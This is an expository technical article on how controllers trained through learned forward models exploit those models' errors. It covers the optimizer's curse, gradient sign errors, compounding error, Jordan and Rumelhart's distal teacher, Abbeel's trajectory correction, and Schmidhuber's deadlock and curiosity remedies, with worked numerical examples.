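# Controllers That Exploit the Errors of Learned Forward Models

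## How a controller learns from a model, and how it is misled

A controller is a function that takes in a machine's current state, such as the position and angle of a truck, and outputs an action, such as a steering angle. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains such functions by reward, a controller is usually called a policy. The real system is whatever the controller must finally work on: a robot, a vehicle, a video game, or a simulator of one of these. Older papers call it the plant, the world or the environment.

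A forward model is a learned function that imitates the real system. It predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and sometimes it also predicts the reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. Some early papers call it an emulator. Later papers call it a world model, usually when it is a large neural network that predicts images or compressed descriptions of them.

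With a forward model, an engineer can improve a controller without running the machine. The model predicts the total reward for each version of the controller, called the predicted return, and a program searches for the version with the highest one. The goal is a high actual return, which is the total reward on the real system. Where the model is wrong, the program may raise the predicted return using the model's errors, while the actual return stagnates or falls. This is called model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it formally through pairs of policies that the model ranks in the opposite order from reality. Researchers encountered the problem with small neural networks around 1990 and still encounter it with the video models of 2026.

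### Training through a model

Someone first runs the real system, often with random actions, and records the state, action and next state at every step. The coverage of these records is how much of the space of possible states and actions they represent. A learning algorithm then adjusts the forward model's parameters until its predictions come close to the recorded next states. The controller comes after this step, and an engineer can use either calculus or search to get good actions from the model.

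The calculus is the chain rule. Suppose a controller with an adjustable parameter w chooses an action u, the action leads to an outcome z, and the engineer wants the outcome z\*. Let the cost be J = ½(z\* − z)². To lower it, one needs to know how it changes with w:

dJ/dw = −(z\* − z) · ∂z/∂u · ∂u/∂w

The factor z\* − z is the miss, which we can measure. The factor ∂u/∂w is the effect of the parameter on the action, which is easy to compute because the controller is software. The middle factor is the effect of the action on the outcome. It depends on the real system, and usually nobody has a formula for it. In *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling* (1989), Jordan and Jacobs replaced it with the derivative of the forward model, called the model gradient. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, computes this gradient by passing the error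 backwards through the model and into the controller.

For example, a truck stops 10 cm too far to the right, and the model predicts that one more degree of left steering would move the stopping point 4 cm to the left. The update then makes the controller steer further left, and the next attempt ends closer to the target. If the model's gradient had the wrong sign, the same update rule would make the controller steer further right, and the miss would grow.

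Most tasks take many actions. A rollout is the sequence of states that results from running a controller step after step, in the model or on the real system, and the horizon is the number of steps over which one chains predictions or counts rewards. Over a rollout the chain rule turns into a recursion, which Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2025), in *First Order Model-Based RL through Decoupled Backpropagation*, write out. In simplified notation:

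ds(t+1)/dw = ∂f/∂s · ds(t)/dw + ∂f/∂u · du(t)/dw

Here f maps state s and action u to the next state, and the learned model supplies the derivatives of f with respect to s and u. A change in w affects the next state through the latest action and through all earlier actions, which have already shifted the current state. A long rollout therefore multiplies many model derivatives together.

Search does not need derivatives, but it requires many more model evaluations than methods that use them. A planner searches for a good sequence of actions by consulting the model each time, instead of storing a fixed controller. One common planner, the cross-entropy method, draws a batch of random action sequences, rolls each one out in the model, keeps those with the best predicted results, draws the next batch near them, and repeats. The machine carries out the first action or first few actions of the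 resulting sequence, and the planner starts again from the new state.

Engineers around 1990 had two reasons to go to this trouble. First, learning takes thousands of attempts, and each attempt on a real machine takes time and may end in a crash. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a widely read tutorial, still lists robotics and healthcare as fields where trials are expensive, and driving as one where they are dangerous. Second, a real machine doesn't provide the derivatives needed to update the controller. Engineers could estimate them by nudging each parameter of the controller and repeating the trial, but a controller with 200 parameters would need about 200 extra trials per update. One backward pass through a model yields all 200 derivatives.

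The best-known demonstration was a simulated truck that learned to back its trailer up to a loading dock. In *Neural Networks for Self-Learning Control Systems* (1990), Nguyen and Widrow first let the truck back up with random steering and trained an emulator, a network with 25 hidden units, to predict its next position and angles. They then trained a controller of similar size by backpropagating the final parking error through the emulator, once for every step of the manoeuvre. They explain that they needed the emulator because the error cannot propagate through the truck itself. Training took about 20,000 backups over 16 lessons. The first lesson started half a truck length from the dock with the trailer already pointing at it, and the last started between one and two lengths away at angles of up to 90 degrees. Near the end of training, the typical error was 3 percent of a truck length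 in the trailer's sideways position and 7 degrees in its angle. Nguyen and Widrow measured the final error with the truck's actual equations of motion, so mistakes in the emulator could distort the direction of an update but not the measured parking error.

Amigo and colleagues use the same division today, generating rollouts with a physics simulator and using a learned model only for the derivatives. Their controllers made a real four-legged robot walk on all four legs and on two. Many other methods take both the rollouts and the derivatives from the model, which makes them more vulnerable to its errors.

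### Three faults in a model

In the simplest kind of error, the model predicts a good result for an action that has a bad one. Such errors are most common where training data is sparse, and a controller in training tends to move into those regions. A model that fits the recorded behaviour well has been shown to be accurate only on the old controller's states and actions. Training is meant to change the controller, so the model must then make predictions for different states and actions. Levine and colleagues call this distribution shift and note that it affects both states and actions.

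A model can also predict correctly and still have a wrong gradient. Jordan and Jacobs noticed how easily this happens when they were training a controller to balance a pole on a cart. Their model took in the state and the action and estimated how soon the pole would fall. But the controller computed the action from the state, so the action gave the model no extra information. The model could therefore give the action arbitrary weight and still make reasonable predictions, while yielding what they called "meaningless derivatives".

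A model can fit its records perfectly and still mislead the controller. Suppose the true outcome is z = u, where u is the action, and every record comes from a controller that sets u equal to the state s. The models ẑ = u, ẑ = s and ẑ = 2s − u all fit these records perfectly, but their derivatives with respect to the action are 1, 0 and −1. A controller trained through ẑ = s therefore receives no learning signal, and one trained through ẑ = 2s − u adjusts its actions in the wrong direction. Jordan and Jacobs found that backpropagation tends to give the action a sensible weight anyway, and they strengthened this tendency with a higher learning rate on the connections from the action. The controller learned to balance the pole in eighteen of their twenty runs. Including random actions in the data addresses the problem more directly, because u then no longer always equals s and the records can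 distinguish the models.

Training on varied data does not guarantee accurate slopes, because two functions can have nearly equal values and very different slopes. Adding 0.01 · sin(1000u) to a perfect model changes no prediction by more than 0.01, but it changes the slope by as much as 10 in either direction. *Model-Augmented Actor-Critic* (2020), which trains controllers by differentiating through a model, states that the method needs accurate derivatives of the objective, not an accurate value. Ordinary model fitting aims at the value. *Gradient Information Matters in Policy Optimization by Back-propagating through Model* also criticizes the fitting step for ignoring gradient error. The harm from gradient error depends mostly on whether the gradient has the wrong sign. *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares true and model-based gradients on a toy problem over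 a range of policies and wrong models, and finds combinations in which the two point in opposite directions.

A recent experiment suggests that wrong predictions and wrong gradients need different fixes. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) planned actions with a world model that predicts compressed image features. They measured how far from the goal each plan ended, both in the model and in the simulator that served as the real system. When they improved plans by following the model's gradient, the distance shrank in the model but not in the simulator, so the gap between the two widened as optimization went on. When they used the cross-entropy method, there was practically no gap.

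They then ran the gradient-based plans in the simulator and retrained the model on what happened. This should have fixed the problem if missing data were the only cause. The success rate stayed at 76 and 80 percent on two of the three tasks and rose from 68 to 88 percent on the third. They got better results by training the model on slightly altered actions and states, choosing each alteration to make the prediction as bad as possible. This smooths the model's response to small changes in the action, and it raised the three success rates to 92, 96 and 98 percent. The result fits well with the explanation that the model's gradients were wrong. This training does not make search safe in general, since a planner that tries enough actions will also find ones that the model overrates.

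Compounding error is the remaining fault, and it needs only small mistakes. In a rollout inside the model, each predicted state is the input for the next prediction. Say each prediction adds a fresh error of at most ε, and the model stretches an existing error by at most a factor L per step. After k steps the error is at most

ε · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

After twenty steps, the limit is about 5ε for L = 0.8, where the system settles down by itself, and 20ε for L = 1. It is about 187ε for L = 1.2, where small differences grow, as when a pole tips over. These are worst cases, and real errors partly cancel. But the dependence on stability also appears in practice. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022), a study of simulated and real machines, found that unstable dynamics were more strongly associated with large errors than anything else it examined.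 The formula can also understate the error because it holds ε fixed, while a rollout that has drifted away from the data reaches states where each single prediction is worse.

Accuracy one step ahead is therefore weak evidence that a model is fit for planning. In *Predictive but Not Plannable*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use planners that score a plan by how close its predicted end state is to the goal in the model's compressed representation of the image. This score can also mislead the planner, because two states can be close in that representation with a wall between them. They trained the model on whole rollouts, and also trained it to estimate whether one state can be reached from another within a given number of steps. On a task with such walls, success rose from 52.8 to 83.6 percent. Because they made both changes together, it is unclear how much of the gain came from reducing compounding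 errors.

### Why optimization finds the errors

An optimizer picks the action with the highest prediction, which may be highest because the action is good or because the model greatly overestimates it. The predictions for the chosen actions therefore tend to be too high, even if the model's errors average to zero over actions picked at random.

If ten actions are equally good and the model's prediction for each carries independent normal noise with standard deviation 1, the model overrates the best-looking action by about 1.54 on average. With a hundred actions the figure is about 2.51, and with a million about 4.9. The overestimate grows only because there are more predictions to choose from; each one is as accurate as before. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect for business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends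 the one with the highest estimate.

The effect does not depend on the normal distribution. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof in two lines. Let a be the action with the highest estimate and b the action that is truly best. Then

estimate(a) − truth(a) ≥ estimate(a) − truth(b) ≥ estimate(b) − truth(b)

The left inequality holds because b is truly at least as good as a, and the right one holds because a has the highest estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, the last difference is zero on average, so the chosen action cannot be underrated on average.

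When ten actions are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its prediction, but no other choice would have been better. Prediction errors lead to worse choices when the model predicts some actions more accurately than others. Suppose we add one familiar action, truly worth 1 and predicted exactly, to the hundred noisy actions that are each truly worth 0. The highest prediction among the hundred will be about 2.5 and will beat the familiar action almost every time, so the controller will get 0 instead of 1. Optimization therefore tends to favor the actions about which the model is most uncertain. Jeff Schneider and Christopher Atkeson, who worked on robot learning, described this tendency of planners in the 1990s.

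Independent noise is a simplification. Smith and Winkler point out that positively correlated errors do less harm, and if every estimate is too high by the same amount, the ranking does not change. The errors of a fitted model are usually correlated between neighbouring actions, since one smooth function produces all the estimates. This correlation can reduce the harm within the data but increase it outside, where the model may overrate a whole region, with estimates that rise towards it and lead the controller there.

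### An example with one action

For example, suppose an action u lies between 0 and 1 and its true reward is u − u². The best action is u = 0.5, with a reward of 0.25. The engineer does not know this and has data only from cautious trials, spread evenly over the range from 0 to 0.2. A least-squares line fitted to these data is about 0.8u + 0.007. It is accurate within that range, with an error of at most 0.007.

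The model's line keeps rising, so the action with the highest predicted reward is u = 1. The predicted reward there is 0.81, but the real reward is 0. Following the model's gradient leads to the same action as searching over actions. The true slope of the reward is 1 − 2u, which falls from 1 to 0.6 within the data, so the model's gradient of 0.8 is a reasonable approximation there. Beyond u = 0.5 the true slope is negative, but the model's gradient is still 0.8.

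If the controller starts at u = 0.1 and increases u in small steps to 1, the predicted reward rises at every step. The real reward rises to 0.25 at the halfway point, then falls to zero. The flawed model therefore helps the controller improve the real reward up to halfway, but nothing in its predictions shows where that improvement ends.

One remedy is to keep the controller near the data. If the engineer caps u at 0.3, the controller chooses 0.3, where the line predicts a reward of 0.25 and the real reward is 0.21. That is still higher than the best reward in the data, 0.16. A cap of 0.5 would have given the highest possible real reward and a cap of 0.9 only 0.09, but the engineer can't tell from the model which cap is better.

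The other obvious remedy is to refit the model after the controller tries u = 1 and receives 0. Suppose the new model follows the data up to 0.2 and then joins the last of those points to the new observation with a straight line.

| Action u | True reward | First model | Refitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
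| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.00 |

The refitted model no longer has the false optimum at u = 1. But its predicted reward now peaks at u = 0.2 and is only 0.10 at u = 0.5, so the controller settles at 0.2 and receives 0.16, less than it did under the cap. Each further trial at 0.2 returns the predicted reward, so retraining changes nothing and the controller stays there. The controller exposes the model's overestimates by trying the actions they favor, but it doesn't try actions whose rewards the model underestimates, so those errors remain.

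To get out, the controller has to take some actions that the model rates as inferior, which is called exploration in reinforcement learning. Very little exploration is enough here. A random deviation to u = 0.25 has a predicted reward of 0.15 but an actual reward of 0.19. After refitting, the model's peak moves to 0.25, and further deviations of that size carry the controller up to 0.5.

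## Jordan and Rumelhart's arm: real errors sent through a wrong model

In the example with one action, the engineer used the first model both to find each change in the action and to score it. An engineer can instead use the model only to find changes and take the score from the real system. In *Forward Models: Supervised Learning with a Distal Teacher*, Jordan and Rumelhart (1992) argued that a controller trained this way can become exact even if its model never does. Their 1991 paper, *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning*, had presented the approach as a way to use supervised learning when an unknown system lies between the actions and the desired outcomes.

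Supervised learning adjusts a network until its outputs match targets supplied by a teacher. In control, often no teacher knows the right outputs. A basketball player who misses can see where the ball went, but nobody can tell the player what each muscle should have done. The teacher in the title is "distal" because it specifies only the distant result. For a robot arm, that result is the position of the hand, while the controller has to output joint angles.

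One way to avoid using a forward model is to record actions and their outcomes, then train a network to predict the action from the outcome. Vijayakumar, in the University of Edinburgh lecture *Learning with Distal Teachers*, explains that this can fail when several actions have the same outcome, because the network averages them and the average may not produce that outcome. For example, an arm with two 1 m segments can place its hand 1.41 m straight ahead by turning the shoulder 45 degrees to the right and bending the elbow 90 degrees to the left, or by mirroring this pose. Averaging the two poses gives a straight arm, which puts the hand 2 m ahead.

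A forward model avoids this problem because each set of joint angles puts the hand in only one place. Training through the model improves whichever pose the controller currently produces, so the controller can converge on one solution without averaging several.

### Three error signals

Let z be the real outcome of an action, ẑ the model's prediction and z\* the target. Jordan and Rumelhart defined three errors from these. *Distal teacher learning in robotic arm reaching with active exploration* (Vališová, 2015) uses the same three for a simulated five-joint arm.

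| Error signal | Formula | Needs a real trial? | What it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | z − ẑ | Yes | The forward model |
| Performance error | z\* − z | Yes | The controller |
| Predicted performance error | z\* − ẑ | No | The controller, inside the model |

Vijayakumar notes that either the performance error or the predicted performance error can train the controller. The predicted one is cheaper, since the machine doesn't have to move. But the two differ by exactly the model's mistake:

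z\* − ẑ = (z\* − z) + (z − ẑ)

If the controller practises in the model until the predicted performance error is zero, the real error is as large as the model's error at the chosen action. Jordan and Rumelhart compared such training to mental practice. They wrote that it can improve a controller when the model is good enough, but can find an exact solution only if the model is exact.

With the performance error, the chain rule and the model gradient give this update of the controller's parameters w after each real trial:

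w ← w + η · (∂u/∂w)ᵀ · (∂ẑ/∂u)ᵀ · (z\* − z)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the step size. The raised T (the transpose) matters only when the action or the outcome has several components, and the derivatives then form a table called a Jacobian matrix. The rule uses only the model's derivative, ∂ẑ/∂u, and not its prediction, so a model that places the hand a metre too far left in every pose does no harm if its derivatives are right.

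### Why approximate derivatives can be enough

Jordan and Rumelhart gave two reasons why this rule can reach an exact solution through an approximate model. One is that every exact solution is a stationary point, where the updates are zero. When the real outcome equals the target, the factor z\* − z is zero, so the update is zero whatever the model's derivatives are, and a wrong model can't move the controller away from an exact solution.

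The other reason is that a step based on an inaccurate gradient can still lower the cost. If g is the true gradient of the cost and ĝ is the estimate obtained through the model, a small step −ηĝ changes the cost by about −η(g · ĝ), where g · ĝ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching components. The cost falls if the inner product is positive, which means that the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart. Training usually handles one target at a time, and a step that helps with one target may hurt with another, so Jordan and Rumelhart claimed only that the steps lower the cost on average.

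This condition allows large errors in the model. Suppose a hand moves exactly as commanded, but the model rotates every direction by 60 degrees. If each correction is half as long as the remaining distance to the target, that distance still shrinks by 13 percent per step, and about 6 percent of the original distance is left after twenty steps. With a rotation of 120 degrees, the distance would grow by 32 percent per step.

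With one action and one outcome, the condition is that the model's derivative has the right sign. *Learning course adjustments during arm movements with reversed sensitivity derivatives* applies the same reasoning to the brain. If the brain's estimates of these derivatives were innate, growth and injury would make them inaccurate, but a person could usually still move well as long as the signs stayed correct. Goggles that reverse the view also reverse the signs, so the same learning process would strengthen the muscle commands it should weaken. To recover, the brain would have to revise its estimates.

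Zico Kolter's 2010 Stanford thesis, *Learning and control with inaccurate models*, built a control method on this idea called the Signed Derivative, which needs only the signs of certain model derivatives. But correct signs are not always enough when one action affects several outcomes. Suppose an action raises two outcomes with true slopes of 1 and 2, but the model's slopes are 2 and 1. If the first outcome is one unit too low and the second is one unit too high, a correction based on the true slopes would reduce the action, while one based on the model's slopes would increase it.

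### A numerical example

Suppose the real outcome is z = 2u and the target is 4, so the right action is u = 2. The model is ẑ = u, which has the right sign but only half the true slope. The controller starts at u = 0 and learns with η = 0.25. Each step adds 0.25 · (4 − 2u) to the action when the controller learns from real errors, and 0.25 · (4 − u) when it practices inside the model. The last two columns show learning from real errors through a model with the wrong sign, ẑ = −u.

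| Step | Real errors: u | Real outcome | Inside the model: u | Real outcome | Wrong sign: u | Real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.75 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 2.31 | 4.6 | −4.75 | −9.5 |
| Limit | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | Diverges | Diverges |

With real errors, the controller learns the right action even though the model is wrong about every action except zero. When it practices inside the model, it does well for two steps, then overshoots and ends at u = 4. The model predicts that this action will hit the target of 4, but the real outcome is 8, so the controller misses by as much as it did before training. If the model has the wrong sign, each correction based on real errors increases the miss by half. An engineer would see this after a trial or two, because the errors come from the real system.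 Practice inside the wrong-sign model would converge smoothly to u = −4, where the model also predicts 4 but the real outcome is −8.

The size of the model's slope also matters, because it scales each learning step. If the slope is m, each step multiplies the real miss by 1 − 2ηm. A slope of 0.1 makes learning slow, and a slope of 10 makes it diverge at a learning rate of η = 0.25, even though the sign is right. A smaller learning rate can fix the divergence, but no positive learning rate can fix a wrong sign.

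Jordan and Rumelhart conceded that a wrong model can also create false stationary points, where learning stops although the real error is not zero. For example, if we instead use the model ẑ = u − u²/2, whose slope is 1 − u, a controller that starts at u = 0 and learns from real errors moves towards u = 1 and stops there, because the model's slope is zero. The real outcome is 2, and the remaining error of 2 has no effect. The true solution at u = 2 is still a stationary point, but the model's slope has the wrong sign there, so a controller that starts slightly to one side of it moves further away. A controller therefore won't necessarily find a solution just because it is a stationary point, since the condition on the inner product also has to hold along the way.

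### The arm with three joints

Jordan and Rumelhart used a simulated arm with three joints, which moved in a plane, to test how good a model has to be. The controller received a target position for the hand and output three joint angles. A position has only two coordinates, so many sets of angles reach the same point, and a network trained backwards, from positions to angles, suffers from the averaging problem.

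Jordan and Rumelhart trained the forward model for different numbers of trials and then trained a controller through it. The model's predictions of the hand's position were off by an average of 0.34 m after 50 trials and 0.11 m after 5,000. The controller learned reasonably fast even with the 50-trial model, and a hundred times as much data reduced the model's error only by a factor of about three, so waiting for an accurate model before training the controller would have been wasteful.

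The arm suits the method because turning a joint moves the hand at right angles to the line from the joint to the hand, so even a crude model can get the direction roughly right. The spare joint also helps, because learning stops with error remaining only where the model predicts that none of the three joints would move the hand along the line of the error. The experiment is good evidence that average prediction error is a poor measure of whether a model can train a controller, but weaker evidence about machines in which the effects of many actions build up over time.

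The model can keep learning after its first 50 trials, because each real trial yields a prediction error for the model as well as a performance error for the controller. Jordan and Jacobs trained both networks together in their pole-balancing task, where learning was slow. They used a learning rate of 0.05 for the controller and 0.3 for most of the model. The model needed the higher rate to keep up with changes in the controller, since its predictions depended on it.

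### What the argument requires

The method needs real trials for as long as the controller is learning, so it loses much of the saving in trials that made forward models attractive. It keeps their other advantage, which is that the derivatives are easy to compute.

The argument also assumes that the controller can reach the target. If the target lies beyond the arm's reach, the real error is never zero, and learning stops at a pose where multiplying the error by the model's derivatives gives zero. That pose may not be the one that brings the hand closest to the target.

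The same thing happens when the cost includes anything besides the miss. Vijayakumar suggests adding a penalty on large actions, so that an arm with spare joints settles into one of the many poses that reach the target. In the numerical example, take the cost ½(4 − 2u)² + ½u². The best action is u = 1.6, with a cost of 1.60. Learning from real errors through the model ẑ = u stops where 4 − 2u = u, at u = 1.33, with a cost of 1.78. The model's wrong slope changes the balance between the two terms, and real trials don't correct it.

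Reinforcement learning usually has this form, because the controller should collect as much reward as possible and has no target value at which the error is zero. In most such tasks, a controller trained with a fixed wrong model can therefore get close to the best behaviour but not reach it.

### Abbeel, Quigley and Ng's correction for whole trajectories

*Using Inaccurate Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel, Quigley and Ng, 2006) extended the idea to tasks with many steps. Its algorithm evaluates each controller on the real system and uses the model only to suggest local changes.

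In a task with many steps, a wrong model distorts the gradient in two ways. Its derivatives are wrong, and it predicts the wrong trajectory, so the program evaluates those derivatives at states that the machine never visits. Abbeel and colleagues remove the second distortion. University of Washington's *Iterative Learning Control*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, gives the procedure. It begins with the controller that is best according to the model and then repeats three operations:

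1. Run the controller on the real system and record the states and actions.
2. For each time step t, add the difference between the real next state and the predicted one to the model: f̂(s, a) + [s(t+1) − f̂(s(t), a(t))]. The corrected model now reproduces the recorded trajectory exactly.
3. Compute the gradient by backpropagation through the corrected model and change the controller a little in that direction.

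The added terms are constants, so they don't change the formula for the model's derivatives. They only ensure that the program evaluates that formula at the real states. In one experiment, Abbeel and colleagues wanted a radio-controlled car to follow a given path, but the threading of the carpet was enough to make the car drift off the path planned with the model. The notes compare the remedy to a shooter who aims at the bull's-eye, sees the shot land to one side, and then aims about as far to the other side.

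The numerical example shows why the changes should be small. According to the model ẑ = u, the best action for reaching the target of 4 is u = 4, but the real outcome is 8. The correction is 8 − 4 = 4, so the corrected model is ẑ = u + 4. If the controller jumped to the best action in this model, it would choose u = 0 and get 0. The correction would then be zero, and the controller would return to u = 4 and keep alternating between the two actions. If it goes only halfway, from 4 to 2, it hits the target.

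Abbeel and colleagues also proved how close the method comes to the best controller. Suppose the model's derivatives differ from the real ones by at most ε. Under certain smoothness conditions, the estimated gradient ĝ then differs from the true gradient g by at most Kε, where K depends on such things as the horizon and the size of the rewards. Jordan and Rumelhart's condition follows from this bound whenever g is longer than Kε. In the identity

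|g − ĝ|² = |g|² − 2 (g · ĝ) + |ĝ|²

the left side is then smaller than |g|², so g · ĝ must be positive and a small enough step improves the real result. Near the best controller the true gradient shrinks while the bound on the model's error stays the same, so the estimated direction can be wrong. The method therefore converges to a region around a local optimum. According to the University of Washington notes, in practice it tends to oscillate there. If the car can follow its path perfectly, the reward's own gradient is zero at every real state, and the perfect controller is again a stationary point.

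The proof assumes a deterministic system, where the same actions always lead to the same states. A correction from one run helps in the next only if the disturbance repeats, as it may with a carpet but not with gusts of wind. Abbeel and colleagues reported near-optimal performance with a crude model and a few real trials. They tested the algorithm on the car and in a flight simulator, and according to Stanford University they later used an extension of it to design controllers for a real autonomous helicopter.

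Amigo and colleagues ran their trials in a simulator instead of on real hardware. For their four-legged robot they used Isaac Gym, which is fast but doesn't provide derivatives. A simulator is also an imperfect model, and a controller can come to depend on its errors. To help the controller work on the real robot, they added a simple model of joint friction to the simulator and varied its parameters at random during training.

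## Schmidhuber's and Brody's networks: controllers stuck on bad actions

Jordan and Rumelhart could use an imperfect model because each real trial supplied an error for the controller and fresh data for the model. Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, a paper for the 1990 NIPS conference on neural networks, described how this arrangement can stop working. If the controller settles on a bad action, the model receives data only about that action. The model learns to predict the action's outcome perfectly but gets no evidence that a different action would have been better. Schmidhuber called this state a deadlock.

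### Two networks with memory

Schmidhuber wanted controllers for tasks in which the current input doesn't determine the best action. For example, a still photograph of a tilting pole doesn't show which way the pole is moving. He therefore made both the controller and the model recurrent, meaning each network feeds its earlier activity back into itself and so keeps a memory of past inputs.

Some of the controller's inputs, the pain and pleasure units, measure how well the task is going. Each has a fixed desired value, which is zero for pain units. The model predicts all the inputs, not only the pain and pleasure units, because an action may cause pain only indirectly, through the states that follow it, and the gradient must pass back through those states to reach the action.

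The controller's parameters w change at every time step. In simplified notation, the update is

w ← w + η · Σ (c − y) · ∂ŷ/∂w

where the sum runs over the pain and pleasure units, y is a unit's actual value, c is its desired value and ŷ is the model's prediction of it. As in Jordan and Rumelhart's method, the error comes from the real system and only the derivative comes from the model. A deadlock can therefore occur even when the controller never practises inside the model.

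The model and the controller can learn one after the other or together. In the sequential version, the model first learns from random interactions with the environment, then its weights stay fixed while the controller learns. In the parallel version, both learn from the start. This saves effort, since the model has to be accurate only in the situations the controller usually meets. It also lets the model adapt to a changing environment, whereas a frozen model fails as soon as the environment changes much. Even so, Schmidhuber called the sequential version safer in *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback* (1990), an overview of his methods.

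### What goes wrong when both learn at once

Schmidhuber listed three faults of parallel training. The most obvious is that an inaccurate model can give the controller wrong gradients. He expected this to matter less over time, because if the model always reached zero prediction error, the controller would eventually follow the gradients of a perfect model of the part of the world it could observe. He conceded that a model may never reach zero error, because gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the error.

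The model can also forget what it learned about one region of states when the controller moves into another, because fitting the new data can overwrite the weights that captured the first region. If the controller later returns to that region, the model's gradients there are wrong again.

The third is deadlock, which can arise as in the earlier example of a false stationary point. With a real outcome of z = 2u, a target of 4 and the model ẑ = u − u²/2, the controller stopped at u = 1, where the model's slope is zero and the real outcome is 2. The model was fixed in that example, but training it further might not free the controller. The model predicts 0.5 at u = 1, and the simplest correction is to add 1.5 everywhere, which makes the prediction there exact but leaves the slope at zero. Repeating the action then produces no prediction error to change the model and no gradient to change the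 controller.

Schmidhuber describes the same fault more plainly, saying that the controller performs "the same silly actions all the time". He thought wrong gradients alone should not be a serious problem as long as the model kept improving. Deadlock is dangerous because it stops the model from improving.

### Noise whose size the network learns

Random variation in the actions gives the model data about the alternatives. In the example, actions of 0.5 and 1.5 produce outcomes of 1 and 3, and any model that fits both must rise between them. The difficulty is to choose how much noise to add, since too little reveals nothing and too much spoils the control. Schmidhuber's solution, which he called adaptive randomness, was to let the controller learn the amount. He replaced each output unit with two units, one for the mean μ of the action and one for the size σ of the noise. (He called σ a variance,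 but in his formula it acts as a standard deviation.) Each time step then works as follows:

1. The controller computes μ and σ from its inputs and its memory.
2. A random number generator draws a number n, usually between −2 and 2, from a normal distribution.
3. The machine carries out the action u = μ + nσ.
4. The real error and the model's derivative together indicate whether u should have been higher or lower.
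5. The controller adjusts the weights behind μ and σ according to ∂u/∂w = ∂μ/∂w + n · ∂σ/∂w.

Suppose μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and n = 0.8, so the action is 1.4. If the error signal favours a higher action, μ rises, and so does σ, because a larger σ would have made this action higher. If the signal favours a lower action, both fall. The noise therefore tends to grow where random deviations lead to improvements and to shrink around an action that looks best.

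The remedy can therefore fail. The rule also shrinks the noise when an action looks best because of an error in the model. In the example with the false stationary point at u = 1, the model's slope is positive below 1 and negative above it, so the updates push most deviations back towards 1 and reduce σ on average. The controller escapes only if the model learns the true slope before the noise fades. A higher learning rate for the model helps, and in one experiment Schmidhuber set it to ten times the controller's.

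The best evidence for learned noise comes from a vision task in Schmidhuber's overview. A controller moved and rotated a small artificial retina, with about 40 inputs, over an image of 512 by 512 pixels until it pointed at a target part of an object. A run usually took about 30 movements, and only the final view counted. When he trained the model first and then froze it, the controller learned correct movements even though the model often predicted the next view wrongly. When he trained both networks together, they were "not appropriate" for the task without noise but could learn it with learned noise. After training, the model predicted well only in the situations that the controller usually encountered, as one would expect from the parallel version. He gave no success rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

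### Extra reward for surprises

Adaptive randomness varies the actions without regard to what the model still has to learn. Schmidhuber proposed a more directed remedy called adaptive curiosity, which gives the controller extra reward whenever the model's prediction differs from what happens. As the controller repeats an action, the model learns to predict the result and the extra reward shrinks. Instead of staying in deadlock, the controller moves on to actions whose results the model predicts badly, and the data from those actions improve the model.

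Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments*, describe the scheme in retrospect as a zero-sum game, in which the controller is rewarded for the prediction error that the model minimizes. They argue that any distraction from the controller's task is temporary, because the extra reward for a discovery disappears once the model can predict it. In an environment that the model can learn completely, only the task reward remains in the long run.

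That answer fails when part of the environment is random. Suppose an agent can toss a coin or explore a room. The model's best prediction for the coin is 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. In the room, the model's error starts at 1 and halves with each visit. Exploring the room gives a total curiosity reward of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which never exceeds 2, while tossing the coin gives 0.25 every time, forever. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of an agent that stays in front of a television showing white noise.

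Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, changed the reward to fix this. He added another network that estimates the size of the model's error in each situation. The controller's reward is the fall in this estimate after the latest observation, so it measures how much the model has improved. In the example, the coin earns nothing once the estimate has settled, and the room earns 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 1 in total. The controller stops seeking out both what it can already predict and what nobody can predict. Around the same time, Richard Sutton used a simpler signal in changing mazes, the time since the learner had last tried an action.

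Schmidhuber tested the new reward in an artificial world with 100 states, whose responses were partly random and partly fixed. The model's error on the fixed responses fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the controller concentrated on states where the model could still improve. The experiment measured only the model's accuracy, not whether a controller trained through that model would perform better or escape a deadlock. On a physical machine, curiosity would also be risky, because some of the outcomes a model cannot yet predict are crashes.

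### The flip-flop and the pole

Two students in Munich, Josef Hochreiter and Klaus Bergner, ran the experiments for the NIPS paper. In one of them the controller had to behave like a flip-flop, a one-bit memory that one signal switches on, another switches off, and that holds its value in between. A pain unit became active whenever the output was wrong, but nobody told the controller the right output, so the system had to try different outputs and model their consequences. The controller had three units besides its inputs and the model had four, and both learned at the same time, with noise in the outputs. Schmidhuber reported that they reached an acceptable solution within a million time steps in 20 of 30 runs.

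He noted that a network with a teacher learns the same task much faster because it receives the gradient that this system has to discover. He did not say why the other ten runs failed. Deadlocks or ordinary local minima could have caused the failures, so the result shows that joint training can work but not how often deadlock prevents it.

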